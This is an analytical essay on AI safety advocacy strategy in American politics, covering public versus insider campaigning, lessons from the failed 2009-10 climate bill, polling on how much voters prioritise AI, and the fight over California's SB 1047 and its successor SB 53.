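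One commenter thought advocates had been too wary of the left. The commenter argued that if more of them had joined left-wing movements, they would have been more suspicious of commercial motives and fewer would have gone to work for AI companies. The author replied that much of the left regarded AI as a scam, which is hard to reconcile with fearing that it will take over the world. Republicans also held power in Washington, and politicians such as Hawley, DeSantis and Senator Marsha Blackburn were already worried about AI. Another commenter expected the real split to be between nationalists and internationalists, which would fit the Fox News poll.

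Some advocates had begun to approach conservatives directly. In September 2025 a psychology professor who described himself as a conservative spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He had found people oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would also ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and called for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence research.

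He reported good questions afterwards and a lot of interest from conservative media. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was glad that someone was telling conservatives about the risk, but asked whether the speaker really shared their fear of atheism and genetic engineering. The reader thought the speech was disrespectful and manipulative if he didn't. The speaker answered that he had been an atheist for decades, now called himself an agnostic, and had no objection to modest genetic selection.

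Green-Lowe wanted advocates to use language that both parties could accept, but the professor used language that one party would love and the other would find offensive. He warned his audience that the AI industry's lobbyists were persuading the administration to let "our political enemies" summon demons. Speeches like this may win allies that a neutral briefing never would, but a Democratic staffer who watched the video would have had good reason to wonder which party AI safety advocates supported.

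## The warning that a quiet issue loses its supporters, 2023 to 2024

Safety groups that avoided public campaigns hoped to keep the goodwill of both parties. Campaigners warned that this goodwill would be of little use once companies started fighting a bill, because a politician who gave in to the companies would lose no votes.

The argument depends on the difference between opinion and salience. Before a congresswoman backs safety audits for AI, she wants to know how many people will vote for or against her because of it. In a district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 might like the idea. But if only 1,000 of them would change their vote over it, and 3,000 of the 20,000 opponents would, she loses a net 2,000 votes by supporting a popular policy. Opponents with money can make this worse by advertising. They can also lobby her in private, and Culpepper found that business does best when voters aren't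 paying attention. She may still agree with the safety groups but stop mentioning the subject.

### Holly Elmore's case for public advocacy

Elmore, of PauseAI, made a detailed case for public campaigns in September 2023, in an essay for an online debate about pausing AI. She came from animal advocacy, where protesters and negotiators often target the same company. The Humane League, an animal charity, both protests against food companies and gets them to promise better treatment of animals. Activists from a more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a factory farm at night, rescue some animals and film the rest. Elmore thought companies were more willing to make promises to moderate groups when the alternative was worse publicity.

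She argued that people in AI safety were doing only the quiet half of this work. That had made sense while most people dismissed the risk as science fiction, but ChatGPT had changed their minds. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76 percent of American adults said they worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence.

She expected public pressure to make insiders more effective. METR, for example, could test the most advanced models only if the companies let it, and had to worry about losing access. If voters were alarmed, companies might be eager for tests that would reassure the public. A politician with worried constituents could also resist industry lobbyists and make fewer concessions in a bill. Even undemanding rules could cause useful delays. Federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of some projects in advance, which takes 3.4 years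 on average. A similar delay would matter a great deal to people who thought AI might become catastrophically dangerous within five years.

Elmore predicted that if safety groups stayed silent, the public would hear about AI from companies and from politicians with their own purposes. She also thought some insider work confused people, because most find it odd that someone would help build a dangerous technology in order to protect the world from it, and may conclude that the person is insincere.

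Since April 2023, many people had told Elmore that clumsy campaigners would discredit everyone in AI safety. Most often they feared that AI companies would stop cooperating. She accepted that this could happen, but thought the risk was shrinking as more people formed their own opinions about AI. Animal advocates rarely worried about this, and in her experience radical vegans made other advocates look reasonable. She expected newcomers to Washington to learn, as the current insiders had over the previous five years or so.

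Others objected that campaigners' demands were vague or unrealistic. Elmore replied that legislatures write the details of laws regardless of what advocates propose, so campaigners' job is to show what the public wants a law to achieve.

She took the fear of partisan division more seriously, calling it the biggest drawback. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to pause AI, and his opponents would start to favour faster development because they couldn't stand to agree with him. She didn't think campaigners could do much to prevent this beyond recruiting a politically mixed coalition. But she expected politicians to fight over AI whether or not safety groups took part.

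Elmore's examples were the campaigns against slavery, for women's right to vote and for the prohibition of alcohol. She admitted that it is hard to prove what caused such changes. She had also picked campaigns that succeeded. These took decades, which is a problem for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, so even a large organised movement may not keep what it wins.

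### Why she asked for a pause

Elmore wanted governments to halt development of the most advanced models worldwide until it was safe to continue. She chose this message partly because people could understand it at once. "Align AI" refers to a technical problem that she thought few voters would follow, and a slight misunderstanding of it could lead to bad policy. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that companies like. She thought that if politicians garbled the demand for a pause, the result would probably still be safe.

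A pause could also appeal to people with different worries, since it would limit job losses and misinformation as well as the risk of extinction. It would require companies to prove their products were safe, and it would make other strict proposals, such as licensing, look moderate. She thought a pause could be enforced because few companies could afford to train the largest models, and nearly all of them bought chips from Nvidia.

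She discussed one serious technical objection, which was that researchers might keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power during a pause, so the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. Regulators might avoid this by raising the permitted amount of computing on a schedule. She thought a pause would gain more time than it risked losing.

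In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov then found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported such a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the poll and got 51 percent.

### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

American environmentalists had already learned that favorable polls can be of little help. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) asked why their climate bill failed in 2010 while President Obama's health reform, debated in Congress at the same time, became law.

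The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions, lowers the limit over time and lets companies trade permits to emit. Its main backer was the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the most important of these groups, had reason to be confident. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley's *The Too Polite Revolution*, it had been the chief architect of the 1990 law on acid rain.

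USCAP's members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate emissions targets and the allocation of permits. They published a plan in January 2009, and that June the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it. Harry Reid, its Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010 because he couldn't find the 60 votes he needed.

Skocpol thought the negotiations had favoured the companies. A company could bargain for easy terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the whole bill. The environmental groups had committed to a deal and had no other plan, so they conceded more and more, including free permits for polluters.

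The groups and their allies had tried to reach the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and the Clean Energy Works campaign sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. But most of the money paid for advertisements that asked people to care about climate change in general and promised unspecified "green jobs". In May 2009 only 24 percent of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that the policy would cost them up to $3,100 a year in higher gas and electricity bills.

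Those opponents also had active supporters in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that grew to about 900 local groups. In the summer of 2009, Tea Party supporters shouted at members of Congress in town hall meetings. In the next year's primaries, they helped defeat Republicans they considered too moderate, including Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade. Other Republicans noticed, including John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills for years but dropped the subject while facing a primary challenge himself.

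Health reformers had prepared differently. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, started work in 2008 with a plan for all fifty states. Each member of its steering committee supplied two staff and at least $500,000 in money or other resources, and all members agreed on detailed demands. The coalition spent $47 million over two years, far less than the climate campaigns. It lobbied nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform.

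HCAN's best-known demand was a public insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. In January 2010 the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote when a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts. HCAN then dropped the public plan and pressed nervous House Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. The climate bill had no comparable network behind it when it got into trouble that spring. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April, environmental groups couldn't agree on what to ask for.

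### How legislators moved away from voters

Skocpol also found evidence that agreement among voters can stop influencing politicians. In 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and Congress passed major laws on air, water and endangered species over the next three years. Environmental groups then hired lawyers, lobbyists and scientists to defend and extend these laws.

For the next two decades, about half or more of each party's supporters said in polls that the government spent too little on the environment. But the two parties' legislators voted less and less alike. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100 based on their votes. The average Democrat scored 29 points higher than the average Republican in 1990, 63.5 points higher in 2000 and 73.5 points higher in 2010. Voters also divided by party in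 those years, but much less. Between 2002 and 2006, Republican voters became more supportive of environmental spending, but their representatives kept voting against it.

After the bill failed, environmentalists had to defend powers they had already won. The House that took office in 2011 tried to strip the Environmental Protection Agency of its authority over greenhouse gases. Fred Upton, a Republican with a moderate record who wanted to chair the committee responsible for energy, renounced his earlier statements about the seriousness of climate change and joined a lawsuit against the agency. AI safety groups had no mass membership that could have hurt Trump politically for repealing Biden's executive order.

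But professional groups had successfully defended the environmental laws against President Reagan in the 1980s, when they had strong public sympathy and a growing number of contributors. An issue can evidently survive for a long time without constant protest. The groups ran into trouble when they faced opponents with organised voters while their own support showed up mostly in polls.

### What Skocpol's critics said

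In Time, a journalist who had written a book about Obama's reforms made the sharpest attack on the comparison with health reform. He found no evidence in Skocpol's report that HCAN had changed a single vote, and insiders she interviewed had dismissed its efforts. He argued that health reform passed because the White House made secret deals with drug and insurance companies and gave wavering senators whatever they wanted, and that the climate bill failed because some Democrats from coal and oil states would never have voted for it. He added that Obama's economic stimulus had put $90 billion into clean energy through backroom bargaining, without a popular movement.

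Eric Pooley, a journalist who had joined the Environmental Defense Fund, defended USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He said the campaigners always knew they needed outside pressure and had sought allies among unions, churches and veterans. These alliances turned out to be weak. The campaigners had to move fast while the president and Congress were friendly, and had no time to build a traditional movement. He also blamed the recession, Obama's decision to put health care first, and the oil industry, which joined the fight in earnest in summer 2009.

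Joe Romm, a climate blogger, gave opponents of the bill 60 percent of the blame, the press 30 percent, and environmental groups a share of the last 5 percent. He wrote in Grist that the worst mistake was failing to use reconciliation, a procedure that lets some bills pass the Senate with 51 votes. Reid had considered it in March 2009, but according to Pooley's book, the heads of the Environmental Defense Fund and Duke Energy talked him out of it. Duke's chief executive saw the 60-vote requirement as a guarantee that the bill would suit his company.

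In *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Senate Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. She thought only pressure from their own states would change such senators' minds. If Romm was right about the procedure, his story still supports her complaint about bargaining with companies, because a USCAP member helped block the easiest way to pass the bill.

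The critics seriously weakened Skocpol's claim about HCAN. She compared only two bills, and they differed in many ways besides the organisations behind them. David Roberts, who agreed with most of her report, pointed out in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* that luck also mattered. He thought that without the filibuster or the recession, the cap-and-trade bill would have passed and everyone would have praised USCAP's strategy.

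The stronger evidence for her argument is the Tea Party. Its voters ended several Republicans' careers and frightened others, and Pooley agreed that the environmentalists had no plan for dealing with them. Roberts concluded that a passionate constituency beats "broad, shallow public support every time". That is too strong, but the climate groups did have that kind of support and still lost. Bill McKibben, who founded the climate group 350.org, thought a real grassroots movement might have changed the outcome, but he acknowledged in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that one hardly existed.

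AI safety differs from climate policy in ways that help each side of the argument. Safety audits would cost AI companies money but wouldn't directly raise household bills, so opponents would find it harder to frighten families. But the safety groups of 2024 had even less grassroots organisation than the environmentalists of 2009, and the Tea Party's anger at the climate bill shows that a big legislative push can also mobilise opponents.

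### Many people worried, few made it their priority

Polls on AI show the same combination of wide agreement and low priority that Skocpol found on the environment. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI development. That month, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) described a Chapman University survey in which people feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change.

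Other pollsters asked people to rank AI against other issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to pick the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of sixteen. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive districts what Congress's top priority should be. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers predicted which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections.

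| Date | What the poll measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Adults who want AI development to go slowly and deliberately | 82% | AI Policy Institute and YouGov |
| October 2026 | Adults who think AI is developing too fast | 64% | Bull |
| April 2026 | Senior staffers who put AI or data centres in voters' top three issues | 6% | Punchbowl News |
| May 2026 | Likely voters in competitive districts who call AI the most important issue for Congress | 1% | Navigator Research |
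| June 2026 | Voters who call AI the biggest issue facing the country | 1% (4% including second choices) | Echelon Insights |

The figures for 2023 and October 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that worry has fallen. The rankings all date from 2026, but AI was less prominent in the news in 2024 and probably ranked no higher then. Navigator Research's four previous surveys, which began in February 2025, didn't offer AI as an answer, but this proves little because they didn't offer housing either.

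The staffers' answers may matter most for legislation, because a member of Congress acts on what her office thinks voters care about. Ninety-three percent of the staffers named inflation and the cost of living. An adviser who brought them a bill on AI safety would be asking them to spend time on an issue that, as far as they could tell, wouldn't affect the election.

An issue can rank low with voters and still matter to politicians, however. In the Echelon Insights poll, only 2 percent of voters named abortion as their first or second choice, yet few politicians would ignore the organisations on either side of it, because those organisations can identify the voters who care and get them to act. In 2024 AI safety did not rank high and had no such organisations.

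Cautious advisers could reasonably conclude from such numbers that a public campaign would fail, because hardly anyone would choose a candidate based on AI. Elmore could answer that campaigns exist to change this. The numbers are consistent with both views, but they weaken any claim that the safety groups already had the kind of public support that politicians would notice.

Voters who did care about AI would also have had trouble deciding whom to reward. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in July 2026 and found that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy.

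### A constituency with other demands

People can organise around AI without help from safety groups, as opponents of data centres did. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built nearby, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Polls on AI usually find much weaker feelings.

Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November midterms, but not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Most Republicans who voted didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Republican politicians might therefore conclude that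 they can ignore these objections, at least in a general election.

These developments weaken the warning that an issue needs professional advocates to keep it alive, since residents formed their own groups. But their demands overlap only partly with those of people who fear extinction. If a town persuades a company to build its data center in the next county, the residents get what they wanted, but the company can still train the same model. Widespread refusals might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, though a company could build abroad instead.

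Workers are another possible constituency. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that the share of U.S. workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27 percent. But a union might settle for retraining or a limit on layoffs, and not care whether anyone had tested a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

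Elmore hoped that a pause would unite such people, since it would address all their concerns at once. But people who join a movement to demand a pause may reject the audits that a safety group could get through Congress. The climate bill had a similar problem. Pooley complained that several environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out of the fight because the bill didn't excite them, and others opposed the final drafts as too generous to polluters. HCAN avoided this by getting its members to agree on their demands early, and by keeping them together when it had to give up the public insurance plan.

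Skocpol concluded from this that a few large organisations can't write a bill and then invite everyone else to support it. She wanted climate reformers to bring in unions, churches and women's organisations, and to change the policy so that ordinary families would benefit. She suggested taxing carbon and returning most of the money to every citizen in annual cheques. Safety audits offer voters nothing as visible as a cheque, so AI safety groups that wanted a constituency might have had to add demands about jobs or children they had never planned to make. Leicht, who later argued against trying to build a popular movement for AI safety, doubted that these groups could keep control of one.

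## The public fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024, three organisations helped a California legislator write a binding law on catastrophic AI risk, then asked voters, celebrities and other organisations to support it. Most safety groups in Washington avoided this approach. Senate Bill 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The campaign was the most direct test that year of the Washington groups' fears about campaigning publicly, though one bill in a state run by Democrats can't show how Congress would have reacted.

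### What the bill required

The bill covered very few companies. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which applied to developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also applied to developers that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if this cost more than $10 million. When the Assembly voted in August, no known model had an estimated training cost as high as $100 million, according to The American Prospect.

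Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered equally severe harm by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, but it did not mention extinction.

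The bill required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. The limit rose to 30 percent for later violations.

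### The sponsors and their allies

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by a blogger who favoured the bill and spoke to anonymous supporters, quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea after attending "A.I. salons" in the city. The bill had three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, helped to draft the bill. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers. The third was Economic Security California Action, which belonged to a progressive organisation that wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI. The group contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

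CalCompute had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it gave a group with other priorities a reason to work for the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, also had its own concerns, and wrote to Newsom mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. Encode Justice then recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to support the bill, and in a later open letter people in show business showed more interest in existential risk. According to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), over 100 organisations and companies had endorsed the bill by September, along with parents' groups and whistleblowers from technology companies.

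Geoffrey Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach", and Yoshua Bengio defended it in *Fortune*. A researcher at a leading AI company told The American Prospect that its conditions "really aren't that bad". Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August, a few days after discussing it with Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Musk had publicly insulted Wiener the month before, so his support is hard to attribute to friendship or party loyalty.

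### Opposition and amendments

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February, and it met almost no resistance at first. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Opposition grew over the summer. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations argued that California should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

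Some of their objections were to specific clauses. An early version required developers to certify that a model was safe. The industry group Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify a model before testing it, and would have to foresee every harmful app anyone might build with it or risk a charge of perjury. The final version instead required an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It also replaced a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board.

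Other objections misdescribed the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* found that misrepresentations had influenced the final amendments. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would badly damage open-source AI, in which developers let anyone download their models. But the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled.

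Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. It then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", stopping just short of endorsing it. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, kept campaigning loudly against the bill. It also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended during the pandemic in breach of the state's Covid rules. Y Combinator, which funds startups, hired its first lobbyist in California, one who was close to Newsom.

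The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Legislators had amended it ten times.

### Did the parties divide?

The best-known politicians against the bill were Democrats. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Zoe Lofgren organised their letter. She and two other signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill a day later. The American Prospect could find no earlier case in which she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill during her decades in Congress. London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, also opposed SB 1047.

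The vote in the Assembly looks more partisan. In the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), forty-six Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill, and nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against it. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows that the bill's four authors were all Democrats, so it would have failed Jason Green-Lowe's test that a bill should have sponsors from both parties.

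The campaign probably didn't cause this division, because Republicans in Sacramento often vote against new rules for business. On the same afternoon, 14 of them opposed a bill on food and beverage products that no Democrat opposed. They didn't reject every rule about AI, though. About an hour earlier, the Assembly had voted 73 to 0 for a bill requiring large AI companies to help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio. The seven Democratic votes against SB 1047 were more unusual, and suggest that the industry's arguments divided the party that was supposed to adopt AI safety as its cause.

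Some proposals made after the veto better support the fear of partisanship. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should back a much broader bill alongside unions, actors and critics of disinformation. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and an opponent of SB 1047, warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He pointed out that some of the actors who supported the bill didn't believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had both covered the bill sympathetically. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had not expected this, and thought the left had become friendlier because safety advocates had shown they would fight technology companies.

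### How the wording of polls changed the result

Both sides commissioned polls. In May the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which described the bill's safety tests and gave no argument against them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). After complaints about AIPI's earlier surveys, its director and Ball agreed on neutral wording for a September poll, which AIPI published as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

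| Date | What the question told people | Support | Oppose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies must test for catastrophic dangers and add reasonable safeguards | 77% | Not reported | David Binder Research |
| July 2024 | Arguments about weapons and cyberattacks; arguments about innovation and "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% | AIPI |
| August 2024 | Small startups could owe tens of millions in fines, and jobs could leave California | 28% | 46% | Rosenblatt |
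| September 2024 | Ball and AIPI's agreed summary of the bill and of each side's case | 62% | 25% | AIPI |

Support was 49 points lower in the Chamber's August poll than in the sponsor's May poll. Opinion may have shifted a little over the summer, but AIPI found majorities in favour both before and after the Chamber's poll, so most of the gap comes from the questions. The Chamber's question didn't mention safety tests or any danger from AI. Earlier in the survey, the Chamber had told people that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. A developer could indeed have owed tens of millions of dollars for repeated violations, but a "small startup" doesn't spend $100 million on training one model. The sponsor's question described the bill more fairly, but left out all of the opponents' arguments.

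The September poll is the most reliable of the four because an opponent of the bill helped write it. It found majorities for the bill among Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent). But respondents had to read a long explanation before answering, and many had probably never thought about the bill. When the poll listed well-known people and organisations on each side, only 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

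Wording also affected whether people wanted California to act. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policies on AI by 51 to 25 percent. In September, when people were asked to suppose that Congress would do nothing, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent still wanted to leave it to the federal government.

Supporters also used polls to resist amendments. In early August, while Anthropic was asking for changes, the AI Policy Institute reported that only 23 percent of Californians wanted a less strict bill, but legislators still weakened it.

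Few voters would have punished a politician over the bill. In AIPI's July survey, 47 percent said their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said less likely. People tend to overstate such effects when a pollster has just described an issue to them. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics.

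### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He thought this could give people "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention public opinion.

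Taken literally, Newsom's first objection had some basis. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum for newly trained models, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. But hardly anyone had asked for rules on small models. Opponents had feared that the bill would cover them, and supporters had promised that it wouldn't. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. A more generous supporter thought Newsom wanted to regulate the companies that use AI instead of those that train it. That approach makes sense for software that does legal work, but a terrorist who adapts a model to design a weapon won't follow California's rules.

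Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed Governor Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, according to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. After ten rounds of amendments, the sponsors apparently still didn't know what the governor wanted, which was a failure of insider work as much as of the public campaign.

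Supporters of the bill blamed Newsom's donors for the veto. Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had rallied other technology leaders to support him. Nobody has shown that this decided the matter, and Newsom may simply have worried about an industry important to the state. Either way, people he knew well were urging a veto, while the sponsors relied on polls of voters who cared little about the issue. He also could not run for a third term as governor, so Californians had few ways to punish him. The fight gives some support to the belief that access matters more than public attention, though investors had better access than experts did.

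### How opponents used talk of extinction

Opponents used the sponsors' fear of extinction against them. Techdirt quoted Hendrycks's 80 percent estimate of the probability of doom and his warning that AI could supplant humans as the Earth's dominant species, then noted that he later worked with Wiener on the bill. It presented the veto as the result of "doomers" frightening people into supporting strict rules. Hendrycks was also accused of a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. He gave up about $20 million of equity, according to Astral Codex Ten.

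The accusation of scaremongering didn't persuade most voters. AIPI's July poll question included opponents' view that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering", and respondents still favoured the bill by almost three to one. Legislators had months to hear about Hendrycks's views and passed the bill by large margins.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he contrasted the bill with others he had signed on "specific, known risks", and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". This suggests that he found the case for SB 1047 more speculative than the case for those bills, which is close to what cautious advisers had feared. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

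The campaign was only a partial test of warnings about extinction, because the sponsors seldom led with them. In their May poll and again after the veto, they cited biological weapons, attacks on the power grid and disruption of the financial system. A campaign that asked Californians to prevent human extinction might have done worse with both voters and legislators.

### Was it a mistake to try?

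Anton Leicht thought the defeat could hurt AI safety outside California. The state was unusually willing to regulate technology, and he considered the bill fairly modest. If it couldn't become law there, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such rules was weak. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier called the bill "a litmus test" that showed which side a person was on. This fits Leicht's point that politicians stopped seeing experts as neutral.

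Green-Lowe agreed that a failed bill could send this message, but thought the alternatives were worse. If advocates warned of disaster for years and never proposed a law, people would ask whether they believed their own warnings. Some would suspect that no workable law was possible, or that the warnings were meant to distract from AI's present harms. If advocates said nothing in public, they would later have to explain why they had kept quiet about a danger they saw coming. He also thought advocates could learn politics only by practising it, and suggested state politics as a less competitive place to start.

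Green-Lowe's argument justifies proposing some law, but not necessarily SB 1047 in 2024. Advocates could have asked for less, or secured the governor's support first. Ball, for example, suggested splitting the bill into separate proposals on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He told Lawfare that requiring companies to publish their safety plans was a good idea, so part of the bill could appeal even to a prominent opponent.

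Later state laws make Leicht's prediction look too pessimistic. An Anthropic lobbyist said in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) that California and New York had advanced strong AI safety laws in 2025 and that Illinois had just enacted the strongest yet. Other states evidently didn't take Newsom's veto as proof that the danger was imaginary. But they might have acted sooner if he had signed the bill, and Congress still had no such law.

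### SB 53, the bill that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The experts included Li. Wiener said he would work with the group. In 2025 he wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

SB 53 kept the idea that Ball had praised. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion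 in damage. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The sponsors of SB 1047 got a law within a year of losing, but gave up much of what they had fought for. SB 53 makes companies explain how they handle catastrophic risks but sets no standard they must meet. SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. In July 2026 a supporter of stricter rules told GBH that none of the state bills then under discussion gave an official the power to block unsafe behaviour.

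## Funders and the Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The sponsors of SB 1047 could pay for staff and polls. Most groups that wanted to lobby or organise citizens depended on a few wealthy donors, who preferred to fund research and training, so a group could want to run a public campaign but lack the money.

### How little money went to advocacy

In 2025 a former researcher at the Center for AI Policy estimated how much AI safety money went to direct advocacy. A rough search of published grants suggested less than 2 percent. The true share was almost certainly higher, because funders don't publish every grant and some funders are especially likely to keep political grants private. Someone familiar with the field's finances guessed 2.5 percent. The former researcher was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent.

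The former researcher guessed that total spending on AI safety was about $800 million a year, which would put direct advocacy at about $20 million, or 2.5 percent. But the total could have been from $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the extremes of that range with those of the range for advocacy's share gives $4 million to $300 million for direct advocacy. The total includes technical research, so the 2.5 percent is a share of all AI safety spending, not of policy spending. For comparison, Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe.

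The former researcher had a stake in the answer. They had spent two years at the Center, which had just closed for lack of money, and were asking readers to fund advocacy and help start a successor. But they acknowledged that the figures were rough, and advocacy's share is small even at the top of the 90 percent range.

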